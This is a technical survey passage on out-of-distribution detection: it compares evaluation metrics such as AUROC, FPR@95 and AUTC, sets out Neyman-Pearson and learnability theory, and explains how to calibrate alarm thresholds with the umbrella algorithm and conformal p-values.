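The curve also stays the same under any strictly increasing rescaling of the score, because it depends only on how the score orders the inputs. We can therefore compare two detectors' ROC curves even if their raw scores are on different scales, such as a number between 0 and 1 for one and a negative log density in the thousands for the other.

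AUROC remains the main metric in recent work. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical-imaging benchmarks, uses it as the primary metric and adds FPR@95 and the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on prevalence. *What Information Matters?* (2026), on graph-structured data, reports the same three metrics. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), on reinforcement-learning agents, recommends AUROC as the principal threshold-free metric and the precision-recall area as a secondary one. Paplhám and colleagues also describe AUROC as standard.

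An uninformative detector should have an AUROC of 0.5, but this holds only if the two groups of inputs are otherwise comparable. In LunarLander, a simulated task of landing a spacecraft, *OOD-RL-Bench* labelled the later part of each undisturbed run "anomalous", as if a disturbance had begun. One detector, which measures how trajectories diverge, got an AUROC of 0.81 although there was no disturbance to detect. Its scores evidently changed over the course of a run, and the AUROC measured how well they separated the later part from the earlier part.

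The benchmark's main protocol therefore compares disturbed and clean scores from matching times. Under that protocol, the same detector's overall AUROC was 0.54. AUROC measures how well a score separates two samples, whatever makes them differ. Image benchmarks could have the same problem if, say, the OOD images came from a different camera.

### The two versions of FPR@95

FPR@95, the usual companion to AUROC, describes one point on the curve. Which point depends on the choice of positive class.

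With ID as the positive class, FPR@95 is the miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%, so it is a Neyman-Pearson criterion with α = 0.05. The designer can set the threshold from ID data alone and use it for every OOD dataset. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), which is about arc welding, defines the metric this way.

With OOD as the positive class, FPR@95 is the false-alarm rate at a detection rate of 95%. Paplhám and colleagues and *What Information Matters?* use this definition. It corresponds to Lin and Gu's reversed problem, with a limit of 5% on misses. Setting the threshold this way requires OOD data, and each OOD dataset in a benchmark gives a different threshold. A deployed detector has to use one threshold for all inputs, so a designer may be unable to reproduce the performance measured this way.

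The likelihood ratio is the best score for both versions, since its curve is at least as high as any other at every false-alarm rate. But the two numbers can be very different. For the normal distributions with means 0 and 2, they are equal, at 36%, because the curve is symmetric. If p_out has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1 and the detector still uses x as its score, it misses 43% of OOD inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate and raises false alarms on 90% of ID inputs at a 95% detection rate.

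Papers do not always make clear which version they report. *OpenMIBOOD* names OOD as the positive class but defines FPR@95 as the false-positive rate when the detector classifies 95% of ID data correctly. Taken literally, that rate would be 5% for every detector, so the definition makes sense only if ID is the positive class for this metric. *OpenMIBOOD* takes its metrics from an earlier benchmark, OpenOOD, which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list among the works that treat ID as positive. Paplhám and colleagues cite a later version of OpenOOD for the metric but define it with OOD as positive. Comparing FPR@95 across papers therefore requires checking which group the 95% refers to.

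### Should a metric reward a wide gap between scores?

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that AUROC does not measure how far apart the ID and OOD scores are. Suppose one detector gives every ID input a score below 0.1 and every OOD input a score above 0.9, while another gives ID inputs scores just below 0.5 and OOD inputs scores just above it. Both have an AUROC of 1, which guarantees only that at least one threshold makes no errors. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues would prefer the first detector because it has a wide range of good thresholds. They doubt that a detector with a very narrow range will work well in deployment, where inputs will be more varied than in a benchmark.

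"Beyond AUROC & Co. for Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance" proposes the area under the threshold curve, or AUTC. For scores between 0 and 1, AUTC is the average of the areas under two curves, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, each plotted against the threshold. Lower is better. A detector that gives every ID input 0 and every OOD input 1 has an AUTC of 0, and one that cannot separate the groups has an AUTC of 0.5. Among nine imaginary detectors in the paper, the one with the worst AUTC had an AUROC above 95%.

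AUTC has a simpler form. The false-alarm rate at threshold t is the probability that an ID score exceeds t, and adding up this probability over all t from 0 to 1 gives the mean ID score. Likewise, the area under the miss-rate curve is one minus the mean OOD score. So

AUTC = ½ × (1 − (mean OOD score − mean ID score)).

AUTC depends only on the distance between two average scores, which changes with the scale of the scores. In the example with means 0 and 2, a designer could convert x to a score between 0 and 1 with a very steep S-shaped function centred on x = 1. Almost every score would be close to 0 or 1, and AUTC would be about 0.16. A nearly flat function would give an AUTC close to 0.5. Both functions are increasing, so they leave the ranking, the ROC curve and every achievable pair of error rates unchanged.

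Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC is sensitive to such transformations, weights both errors equally, and encourages extreme scores even when a user wants the score to be an accurate probability. They recommend reporting AUTC with the error rates at a fixed threshold chosen without using the OOD datasets in the final test.

The sensitivity to scale seems a serious weakness. If a designer sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of ID scores, the steep and flat versions of the score flag the same inputs, so the wider gap brings no benefit. The objection is still correct that a high AUROC doesn't show where to set the threshold, or whether one threshold will work for several kinds of OOD input.

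Their experiment with real detectors gives little support to AUTC as a remedy. They compared ODIN with SNGP, a network whose final layer approximates a Gaussian process, both trained on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, the two metrics disagreed about which was better:

| | ODIN | SNGP |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| AUTC (lower is better) | 33.6% | 26.4% |
| Miss rate at 5% false alarms | 4.3% | 14.1% |
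| Miss rate at a threshold tuned on CIFAR-100 | 0.5% | 3.2% |

SNGP had the better AUTC, but ODIN missed fewer images at both thresholds, and its miss rate changed less between them. ODIN did raise slightly more false alarms at the second threshold, 19.6% against 16.2%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note that, for each detector, the miss rate changed most on the dataset with the highest AUTC. But that dataset also had the lowest AUROC, so the pattern isn't evidence for one metric over the other. They leave it to future work to establish whether separation makes detection more robust.

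Zhang and Du (2026), in *Bounded AUKS*, repeat the objection for systems that locate defects in photographs of manufactured goods. Many of these systems now have AUROCs near 99% on the standard datasets, although their defect maps differ visibly in quality. Zhang and Du start from the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, integrated over thresholds from 0 to 1. This integral equals the mean OOD score minus the mean ID score, or 1 − 2 × AUTC, so it ranks detectors exactly as AUTC does.

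They found that this full-range metric ranked detectors poorly. On VisA, one of their two datasets, the system it ranked first came ninth out of ten by AUROC, and they report that its rankings did not match the visible quality of the results. They attribute this to the many thresholds at which both rates are high or both are low. Since the metric is equivalent to AUTC, these findings are also evidence against AUTC.

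Their remedy is to average the difference only over a range of thresholds computed from normal images. They estimate that the false-alarm rate is roughly 11% to 16% at one end of this range and about 1% at the other. The bounded metric therefore covers the left part of the ROC curve, where a user is more likely to operate. Stretching the scores unevenly within the range would still change the metric.

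Zhang and Du support the bounded metric mainly with examples judged by eye. For pictures of cashews, the AUROCs of three systems were within about 0.002 of one another, and the system with the cleanest defect maps had the lowest. The bounded metric ranked the three in order of their visible quality. On averages over all of VisA, however, its top four systems were the same as AUROC's, in the same order.

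## When the out-of-distribution inputs are not known in advance

Computing the likelihood ratio requires p_out, which designers rarely know. A self-driving car may encounter a mattress, a carnival float or a loose horse, and nobody can list every such object in advance, let alone say how often each will appear. The alternative hypothesis then becomes "x comes from some distribution other than p_in", as Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) put it in *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective*. Statisticians call this alternative composite because it contains many distributions.

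### Why no single test is best

A composite alternative would not be a problem if one test were the best against every distribution in it. Such a test, called uniformly most powerful, has a false-alarm rate of at most α, and no other test within that limit has a higher detection rate against any of those distributions.

Such a test exists, for example, when p_in is N(0, 1) and p_out is N(μ, 1) for some unknown positive μ, where N(m, v) is the normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The earlier cut-off of 1.645 is then best whatever μ is, so the designer needs to know only the direction of the shift.

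If p_out could be either N(2, 1) or N(−2, 1), the best tests use opposite tails:

| Rule with 5% false alarms | Detection rate for N(2, 1) | Detection rate for N(−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flag x above 1.645 | 64% | 0.01% |
| Flag x below −1.645 | 0.01% | 64% |
| Flag x more than 1.96 from zero | 52% | 52% |

A uniformly most powerful test would have to detect 64% in both columns, but by the uniqueness part of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, only the rule in the top row reaches 64% against N(2, 1). Adding more alternatives can't create such a test, so none exists when the alternative is "anything other than p_in" either.

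The two-sided rule is still the best compromise between these two. If OOD inputs come from each of them equally often, the mixture is a single alternative with

g(x) = ½ exp(2x − 2) + ½ exp(−2x − 2),

which grows as x moves away from zero in either direction. The two-sided rule is therefore the likelihood-ratio test for the mixture, and no rule with 5% false alarms can average more than 52% over the two distributions. Nor can any rule guarantee more than 52% against whichever one turns up. Not knowing the side costs 12 percentage points.

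The compromise fails against other alternatives, such as a narrow p_out around zero, where the two-sided rule detects almost nothing and flagging 5% of inputs at random would detect more. Any test that is more likely to flag some ID inputs than others has this weakness. Its average probability of flagging an ID input is at most α, so the probability must be below α for some of them. If p_out produces only those inputs, the test detects fewer of them than flagging at random with probability α would.

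### A score that cannot beat chance

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved a related result about whole ROC curves. It covers any score that turns one input into one number, even a score computed from perfect knowledge of p_in, provided the score does not always determine the input. More exactly, with positive probability under p_in, the score must take a value for which the distribution of x given that value is not concentrated on a single point. Then, for some distributions p_out different from p_in, every rule based on the score has a detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate, so the ROC curve is the diagonal and the AUROC is 0.5.

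The proof constructs such a p_out from p_in by moving probability between inputs with the same score, which leaves the total probability of each score unchanged. Suppose two inputs have the same score and each has probability 0.3 under p_in. Let p_out give them probabilities 0.15 and 0.45 and match p_in on all other inputs. A detector that uses only the score must treat the two inputs alike, and their total probability is 0.6 under both distributions. The scores of ID and OOD inputs therefore have the same distribution.

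This can happen even when the two distributions are not similar. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, p_in is a standard normal distribution in two dimensions, and the score is the log density, which depends only on a point's distance from the origin. To produce an OOD point, they draw a point from p_in and move it onto the diagonal line x₁ = x₂ without changing its distance from the origin. The score therefore has the same distribution for ID and OOD points and can't separate them. Yet anyone who knew p_out could detect the OOD points perfectly by flagging points on the line, where an ID point falls with probability zero.

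The theorem does not apply to a score that identifies every input exactly, but such a score can still perform badly. The score x is an example in one dimension, and its AUROC against N(−2, 1) is 0.08. For photographs, the theorem's condition is easy to meet, since a single number has to summarise thousands of pixel values.

In the theorem, p_out is chosen after the score, and it may be a distribution few users care about, such as points on a diagonal line. The theorem therefore does not imply that detectors fail on the inputs people care about. But it does show that knowing p_in, however well, is not enough to guarantee good detection, so someone also has to decide which other distributions matter.

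### What a detector can learn from ID data alone

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses learning theory to study how much a designer must assume about p_out. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends its results.

In this framework, the designer specifies a set of possible pairs (p_in, p_out), and the learning algorithm receives samples from p_in only. The algorithm's risk is the share of inputs it will misclassify in use, which equals the earlier expected cost when every error has a weight of 1.

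Detection is uniformly learnable if, for any tolerance, one sample size is enough to bring the risk within that tolerance of the lowest achievable risk, with high probability, for every pair in the set. It is non-uniformly learnable if the required sample size may differ from pair to pair.

Detection can be impossible to learn even under the natural assumption that p_in and p_out have disjoint supports, meaning roughly that they never produce the same input. Anyone who knew both supports could detect perfectly, but a finite sample is compatible with infinitely many pairs of distributions, which disagree about inputs outside the sample. A detector therefore risks misses if it accepts those inputs and false alarms if it flags them. According to Garov and Chaudhuri, Fang and colleagues showed that disjoint supports do not make detection uniformly learnable when the algorithm chooses from a set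 of rules with finite VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that even non-uniform learning can fail, and that allowing every possible rule does not help. For any algorithm, some pair leaves an expected risk of at least π(1 − π), or 25% when half the inputs are OOD.

Fang and colleagues conjectured that detection is uniformly learnable whenever a set of rules with finite VC dimension contains a perfect one. Garov and Chaudhuri disproved this with a set in which each rule accepts all but one of the numbers from 0 to 1. The set's VC dimension is only 1, but a learner can't identify the excluded number from a sample of ID numbers.

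Stronger assumptions help, as their results show. "No" here means that the assumption is not enough to guarantee learning.

| Assumption about every pair | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Only with a known bound on the size of the ID region |
| Disjoint supports, and p_in or p_out has a density of known smoothness | Yes | Only with such a bound |
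| Disjoint supports and a convex ID region, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| The same, and p_in also has a density | Yes | No, even with such a bound |

When the ID and OOD supports are more than τ apart, a detector can accept any input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never misses an OOD input, because none can be that close to an ID one, and its false alarms become rarer as more training examples fill the ID region. The detector needs no OOD samples to control its miss rate, but its designer must know τ. Nobody knows τ for photographs, and its value depends on how one measures the distance between two pictures.

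Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties of this kind. This is plausible, but it would mean that success on a benchmark depends on how far its OOD data lie from the ID data. Caron and colleagues study the opposite extreme, using tests that judge whole batches of inputs. If p_out approaches p_in quickly enough as the batches grow, the detection rate never rises above the false-alarm rate.

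### Supplying the missing alternative

Many detectors avoid the problem by replacing p_out with a substitute, which Zhang and Wischik call an OOD proxy. The simplest proxy is Bishop's constant density, which amounts to flagging inputs with a low p_in(x).

This can go badly wrong. Let p_in be N(0, 1) and p_out be N(0, ε²), with ε below 1. The average log density under p_in is

- −½ log 2π − ½ for ID inputs,
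- −½ log 2π − ½ε² for OOD inputs.

The OOD inputs have the higher average log density. With ε = 0.1, the average is −1.42 for in-distribution inputs and −0.92 for OOD inputs. Flagging low densities gives an AUROC of about 0.06, while flagging high densities gives about 0.94, the best possible for this pair of distributions. The detector uses the exact density, so none of this is due to estimation error.

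Whether a density is constant also depends on how the input is represented. If we replace each x by its percentile under N(0, 1), ID inputs become uniform between 0 and 1. Every input then has the same ID density, so that density is useless as a score. The likelihood ratio does not change, because the conversion multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point. Li and colleagues make this general argument against using p_in(x) as a score.

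Photographs can produce the same reversal as the narrow normal distribution. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and used house numbers from SVHN as OOD inputs. PixelCNN++ is a network that assigns a probability to an image by predicting its pixels one at a time. Flagging images with a low likelihood gave an AUROC of 0.095, so in about nine out of ten random pairs of a house number and a CIFAR-10 image, the house number had the higher likelihood.

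Ren and colleagues blamed the background. In pictures of clothing, an image's likelihood correlated strongly with its number of black pixels (0.85). In bacterial DNA, it depended on the share of the letters G and C. Suppose an input's probability is the product of the probabilities of its background and its meaningful content. Dividing by the probability from a second model that captures only the background could then cancel the background factor. To train such a model, they randomly replaced some of the values in each training example, usually 10% to 20%, which damages objects but largely preserves background statistics. This model serves as p_out in the ratio.

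| ID data | OOD data | AUROC, likelihood alone | AUROC, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.095 | 0.931 |
| Pictures of clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.973 |
| Bacteria discovered before 2011 | Bacteria discovered after 2016 | 0.626 | 0.732 |

These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much the choice of alternative matters, because the ID model is the same in both columns. The method also used some OOD data, since Ren and colleagues chose the settings for the test on house numbers using greyscale CIFAR-10 images as practice OOD inputs.

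A file compressor can also supply an alternative. In a method by Serrà and colleagues, which Zhang and Wischik describe, the proxy gives an image a probability proportional to 2 to the power −L(x), where L(x) is the image's length in bits after compression. Up to a constant, the log ratio in base 2 is then

−log₂ p_in(x) − L(x).

Suppose a plain image has −log₂ p_in(x) = 1,200 and compresses to 1,000 bits, while a detailed one has −log₂ p_in(x) = 5,000 and compresses to 6,000 bits. The plain image has a far higher density, but its score is 200, against −1,000 for the detailed image. The ratio ranks the plain image as more OOD because its density is low for an image that compresses so well.

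Other designers collect real outliers, such as a large, varied set of pictures from the web. How well this works depends on how closely the outliers resemble the OOD inputs that later arrive. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "OOD" class. The network recognised bottles and cans as OOD, since they look like cups, but often failed to recognise hamsters and mice as OOD, since they are closer to porcupines. In another experiment, they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain about a set of outlier images. Detection improved on most benchmarks but not on handwritten digits. The classifier's accuracy also fell by more than ten percentage points on images of ID classes whose appearance had changed.

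*Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Generic Representation* (Vojíř, Šochman and colleagues, 2023) presents GROOD, a detector that makes the whole procedure explicit. GROOD takes image features from CLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions, and uses them to compute two numbers for each ID class, the output of a linear classifier and a measure of how close the image is to the class average. It fits a normal distribution to these pairs of numbers for each class. For p_out it uses a very broad normal distribution centred on zero, where both numbers indicate a poor match. It then solves a Neyman-Pearson problem for each class, with the same limit on false alarms.

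The test is optimal if both normal distributions are right, but Vojíř and colleagues chose the broad one by hand. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and a false-alarm rate of 5%, GROOD missed almost no house numbers and 13% of CIFAR-100 images. With aircraft as the ID data, its AUROC was only 0.54 on a difficult set of unfamiliar aircraft variants. The authors attribute this to CLIP, whose features don't seem to capture the differences between variants, and a reasonable p_out can't restore information that is missing from the two numbers.

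### Wrong test or wrong model?

Researchers disagree about why a model trained on the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 gives a high density to the house numbers in SVHN. Zhang and Wischik argue that this needs no explanation, because density is the wrong test for comparing two distributions. In their view, SVHN may sit inside CIFAR-10, with a similar mean and a smaller variance, as N(0, ε²) sits inside N(0, 1).

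Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, also blame the test, and propose another. In a standard normal distribution with d dimensions, the density is highest at the origin, but nearly all samples lie at a distance of about √d from it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so that distance would be about 55. The density at the origin is e^1536 times as high as at that distance, yet samples practically never fall near the origin because the region around it is so small. Inputs with an unusually high density are therefore as suspicious as those with an unusually low one. For a single input, the typicality score is

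|−log p_in(x) − H|,

where H is the average of −log p_in(x) over the training data. For a batch, the first term becomes the batch average.

Nalisnick and colleagues tested batches of images using Glow, another kind of density model. When Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, but only about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. When they trained Glow on celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 images received almost the same range of densities as the faces, and the test could not separate them.

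Typicality also involves a choice of alternative. Li and colleagues point out that the origin looks atypical if the statistic is a point's distance from the origin, but typical if it is the average of the point's coordinates, which is close to zero for almost every sample. Knowing p_in gives no reason to prefer the distance. The typicality score also depends only on the density, so it can't detect the points on the diagonal line either.

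Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute the failure to the model's estimate of the density. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the true CIFAR-10 distribution, even after infinitely many attempts. If the true density is zero on house numbers, a detector using it would detect every one of them, so the trained network must have estimated the density wrongly.

Such networks can assign higher probability to house numbers than to ID images, yet still produce convincing pictures and not generate house numbers. For example, let p_in be uniform over a million images, and let there be 100 OOD images. A model moves one ten-thousandth of the total probability from the ID images to the OOD ones. Each OOD image now has probability 0.000001, slightly more than any ID image. Yet the model generates an OOD image only once in 10,000 attempts, and the average log probability of ID images falls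 by just 0.0001. The error would hardly affect the usual checks on a generative model, although it ruins OOD detection.

They also retrained PixelCNN++ on pictures of clothing while lowering the probability of handwritten digits. The AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, and the average log likelihood of the clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. The network can therefore represent a density that separates clothing from digits, but ordinary training does not produce it. The evidence is limited because the retraining used the same kind of OOD images as the test.

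They also doubt that the two distributions overlap because a wrong model could then detect better than the true one. This argument is weaker, since the Neyman-Pearson lemma gives no reason to expect the true density to detect best when it isn't equivalent to the likelihood ratio. They show that a wrong model can do better by treating one Glow network as the true p_in and celebrity faces as OOD. The true density had an AUROC of 0.96, and a cruder model had 0.98. Li and colleagues give a simpler example, with N(0, 1) as p_in and N(2, 1) as p_out. The exact density has an AUROC of 0.86, while a model whose mean is far too low approaches the optimum of 0.92, because its density falls steadily as x rises.

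The two explanations differ on whether the true CIFAR-10 distribution could produce a house number, and Zhang and colleagues concede that nobody can test this. Misestimation seems the better explanation for house numbers, but that doesn't make density a reliable general score. Designers only have estimated densities, and where ID and OOD inputs overlap, even the exact density can put them in the wrong order.

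### Detectors that measure something else

Most image detectors take their scores from a classifier rather than estimating a density. Li and colleagues object that such scores don't measure whether an input came from another distribution. Uncertainty scores measure doubt about the in-distribution label, and feature-based scores measure distance from the training data in the network's internal representation.

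The idea of a proxy makes the first complaint more precise. Zhang and Wischik note that a score based on the entropy H(x) of the predicted labels, a measure of how evenly the classifier spreads its probability, is a likelihood-ratio test against

p_out(x) ∝ exp(H(x)) × p_in(x).

This alternative contains only inputs that the ID distribution p_in could produce, with ambiguous ones more common than under p_in. A detector built for it may still catch new kinds of objects, but only if they confuse the classifier.

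Uncertainty scores sometimes fail to separate OOD inputs from ID ones. Li and colleagues found that several ImageNet classifiers were as confident about pictures of striped textures as about ID images, so their uncertainty scores did no better than chance. Scores from a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another also failed on sentence pairs from a dataset based on image captions. At a 5% false-alarm rate, they missed at least 95% of these pairs, which is no better than flagging at random. This second failure matters less if the detector's job is to prevent mistakes, because the captions dataset uses the same three labels and the model may well have labelled many of the pairs correctly.

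Li and colleagues reject the common reply that detectors should use epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from having too little training data. They argue that it disappears as the ID data grow, even though OOD inputs remain. In a small experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, a detector based on epistemic uncertainty got worse as they added training data.

For feature-based scores, they separated two sources of error. They first trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, to see how well a detector could do if the OOD data were known. Even with the largest network they tried, the error (one minus the AUROC) was more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from new classes. They call this error irreducible for any method that uses these features, which is too strong a claim because a nonlinear classifier might separate the images better.

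The other source of error is that most features are irrelevant to a given kind of OOD input. Li and colleagues looked for the directions in feature space that best separated ID images from a particular OOD dataset, and measured distance only along those. This raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals, so one can't choose the right directions without knowing which kind of OOD input to detect.

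Classifier scores may still be useful, and Li and colleagues accept that they sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. A score that measures one property can rank inputs well by another if the two are correlated in the test data. Li and colleagues propose estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. This is the right target, but it requires a p_out, and they admit that examples of "anything else" help only when they represent the inputs that will arrive in use.

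### A curve for one detector and one test set

A published ROC curve describes how a detector performs on a particular set of OOD inputs. ODIN, for example, had very different miss rates on Tiny ImageNet and SVHN.

Benchmarks often report the average AUROC over several OOD datasets, but this average still depends on the choice of p_out. For a fixed detector and fixed ID data, it is exactly the AUROC against a mixture in which every dataset has equal weight. That mixture is the benchmark's p_out, and the number of datasets of each kind determines how much weight that kind gets.

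Those proportions can determine which detector performs better. Vojíř and colleagues compared GROOD with a detector that uses a classifier's largest logit, with some bird species as ID data and others as OOD. GROOD had the higher AUROC on the "easy" OOD species, 0.917 against 0.883. The largest-logit detector did better on the "hard" ones, which share more attributes with the ID species, with 0.793 against GROOD's 0.728. The largest-logit detector has the higher average AUROC if the two groups are weighted equally, but GROOD has the higher average if more than about 66% of the OOD birds are easy.

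## Setting a threshold that keeps false alarms below a limit

A deployed detector needs a single threshold, even though a benchmark can average over all of them. In the example where p_in is N(0, 1) and the limit on false alarms is 5%, the threshold of 1.645 came from the formula for the normal distribution. For a real detector, nobody knows the distribution of ID scores, so the designer has to set the threshold using a calibration sample, which is a finite set of ID inputs not used to train the score.

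### Why the 95th percentile often breaks a 5% limit

The obvious method is to pick a threshold that 5% of the calibration scores exceed. With 100 calibration inputs, the designer uses the 95th-lowest score, which leaves five above it. The false-alarm rate on the calibration sample is then exactly 5%, but the rate on new ID inputs depends on where the 95th score fell. If the sample contains unusually few high scores, the threshold is too low and the true rate is above 5%.

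*Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) reports a simulation with ID values from N(0, 1) and OOD values from N(2, 1). A threshold was set from each of 1,000 datasets, which had about 500 ID values each. Only about half of the thresholds kept the true false-alarm rate within the 5% limit. Averaging the false-alarm rate over five parts of the data, as in cross-validation, did not help. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that errors in estimating a threshold are roughly symmetric, so the estimate is too low about half the time.

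A larger calibration sample makes the violations smaller but only slightly less frequent. With 100 calibration inputs, the true rate typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points. With 10,000, the difference is about 0.2 points, which many users could ignore, but just over half of the thresholds still give a rate above the limit.

### The umbrella algorithm

Tong, Feng and Li's remedy is to make the threshold stricter by an amount that depends on the sample size. They call this an umbrella algorithm because it works with any score. The user chooses the limit α and a tolerance δ, the acceptable probability that the threshold's false alarm rate exceeds α.

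1. Split the ID data in two. Train the score on one part, along with any OOD examples, and hold out the other part, which contains n inputs.
2. Compute the held-out scores and sort them from lowest to highest. Each is a candidate threshold.
3. For the k-th lowest score, compute the probability v(k) that its true false-alarm rate exceeds α.
4. Choose the lowest candidate for which v(k) is at most δ, since a lower threshold detects more OOD inputs.

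Step 3 looks impossible without knowing p_in, but it needs only a coin-tossing argument. Let q be the threshold whose true false-alarm rate is exactly α. The k-th lowest score breaks the limit if it is below q, which happens when at least k of the n scores are below q. Each score independently has a probability 1 − α of being below q. The number below q therefore has a binomial distribution, and

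v(k) = sum over j from k to n of C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j scores from n. Neither p_in nor the score appears in the formula. It is exact for continuous scores, and ties can only make the true probability lower.

With 100 held-out inputs and α = 0.05, the candidates are:

| Threshold | Held-out scores above it | Probability of breaking the 5% limit |
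|---|---|---|
| 95th lowest score | 5 | 62% |
| 96th | 4 | 44% |
| 97th | 3 | 26% |
| 98th | 2 | 12% |
| 99th | 1 | 3.7% |
| 100th | 0 | 0.6% |

For δ = 0.05, the algorithm picks the 99th score, so only one of the 100 held-out inputs would set off an alarm.

The next table shows how much this safety margin lowers the detection rate for N(0, 1) and N(2, 1), again with α = δ = 0.05. A designer who knew p_in would allow the full 5% false alarm rate and detect 64% of OOD inputs.

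| Held-out ID inputs | Threshold chosen | Average false-alarm rate | Detection rate at that false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Highest score | 1.7% | 45% |
| 100 | 2nd highest | 2.0% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 39th highest | 3.9% | 59% |
| 10,000 | 464th highest | 4.6% | 63% |

The loss can be much worse on small datasets. Liu and colleagues applied the algorithm to a neural network that sorts 188 chemical compounds by how strongly they cause mutations. They wanted to misclassify at most 3% of the 125 strongly mutagenic compounds, and tolerated a 40% chance of breaking that limit. With an ordinary cut-off of 0.5, the network broke the limit in 86% of trials. With the umbrella threshold, it broke the limit in 40%, as intended, but its error rate on the other compounds rose from 19% to 85%.

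### The smallest usable calibration sample

The highest held-out score is the strictest threshold the algorithm can choose. It breaks the limit only if all n scores are below q, which has probability (1 − α)^n. The algorithm therefore needs

(1 − α)^n ≤ δ, or n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

The inequality changes direction in the second form because log(1 − α) is negative. For α = δ = 0.05, the smallest n is 59, since 0.95^58 is 0.051 and 0.95^59 is 0.048. With δ still at 0.05, the minimum rises to 299 inputs for α = 0.01 and 2,995 for α = 0.001, or about 3/α in each case.

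The minimum number of inputs is 45 for α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, and 29 for α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Tong and colleagues swap these two numbers. The inputs must all be held out from training. The minimum is enough for a valid threshold, but a detector using that threshold may detect very few out-of-distribution inputs.

A designer with fewer than 59 held-out inputs could set the threshold above every held-out score, but would have to assume a shape for the distribution beyond those scores. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, discuss a lung-cancer dataset with only 31 patients in the group whose errors they want to limit. They derive a threshold that has no minimum sample size by assuming that both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance. This assumption is reasonable for data that are close to normal, but for a neural network's scores it replaces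 a guarantee with a guess about the upper tail, where a calibration sample has the fewest points to check it.

### Conformal p-values

Much of the OOD literature reaches a similar rule through conformal p-values. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) use them to turn the output of any outlier detector into a valid test. With higher scores meaning "more OOD", the conformal p-value of an input x is

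p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s(x)) / (n + 1).

A small p-value means that few calibration inputs look as unusual as x. The detector flags x when p(x) is at most α.

The rule works because, if x is ID, its score comes from the same distribution as the n calibration scores, so it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined order. The probability that it is among the top 5% of places is therefore at most 5%. Adding one to the top and bottom of the fraction counts x itself and prevents a p-value of zero. Without this correction, the rule uses the ordinary percentile as its threshold. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which detects failures in robots, uses the uncorrected percentile and so describes its error level as approximate.

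With 100 calibration inputs and α = 0.05, the detector flags x if at most four calibration scores are at or above s(x), since 5/101 is just below 0.05. The threshold is therefore the 96th-smallest score, and there is a 44% chance that its false-alarm rate exceeds 5%. The guarantee still holds because it averages over calibration samples as well as new inputs. Some samples give a false-alarm rate of 3% and others 8%, and the average is 4.95%.

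*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) states that this rule has "a false-alarm probability of at most α". This is correct on average over calibration datasets, but a hospital that calibrates its detector once could easily mistake it for a limit on that detector's own false-alarm probability. Bates and colleagues point out that a researcher with one particular dataset can conclude very little from the average guarantee about how the detector will perform from then on.

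A detector's false-alarm rate varies with the inputs used to calibrate it. For continuous scores, earlier work gives the exact distribution of this rate as Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where n is the number of calibration inputs, α is the false-alarm limit, and ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. The standard deviation relative to the mean is roughly 1/√(nα), so it depends mainly on nα, the number of calibration inputs expected above the threshold. With 1,600 calibration inputs, this relative spread is about 8% for a limit of 10%, but 25% for a limit of 1%.

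### A guarantee for the sample in hand

*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) uses the Beta distribution to get a guarantee for a single calibration set. It compares the conformal p-value with a cut-off stricter than α, chosen so that the false-alarm rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. With 100 calibration inputs and α = δ = 0.05, the cut-off is 2/101, or about 0.02. This puts the threshold at the 99th score, the same place as the umbrella algorithm. The two methods always agree for a single continuous score, because the Beta and binomial calculations give the same probability.

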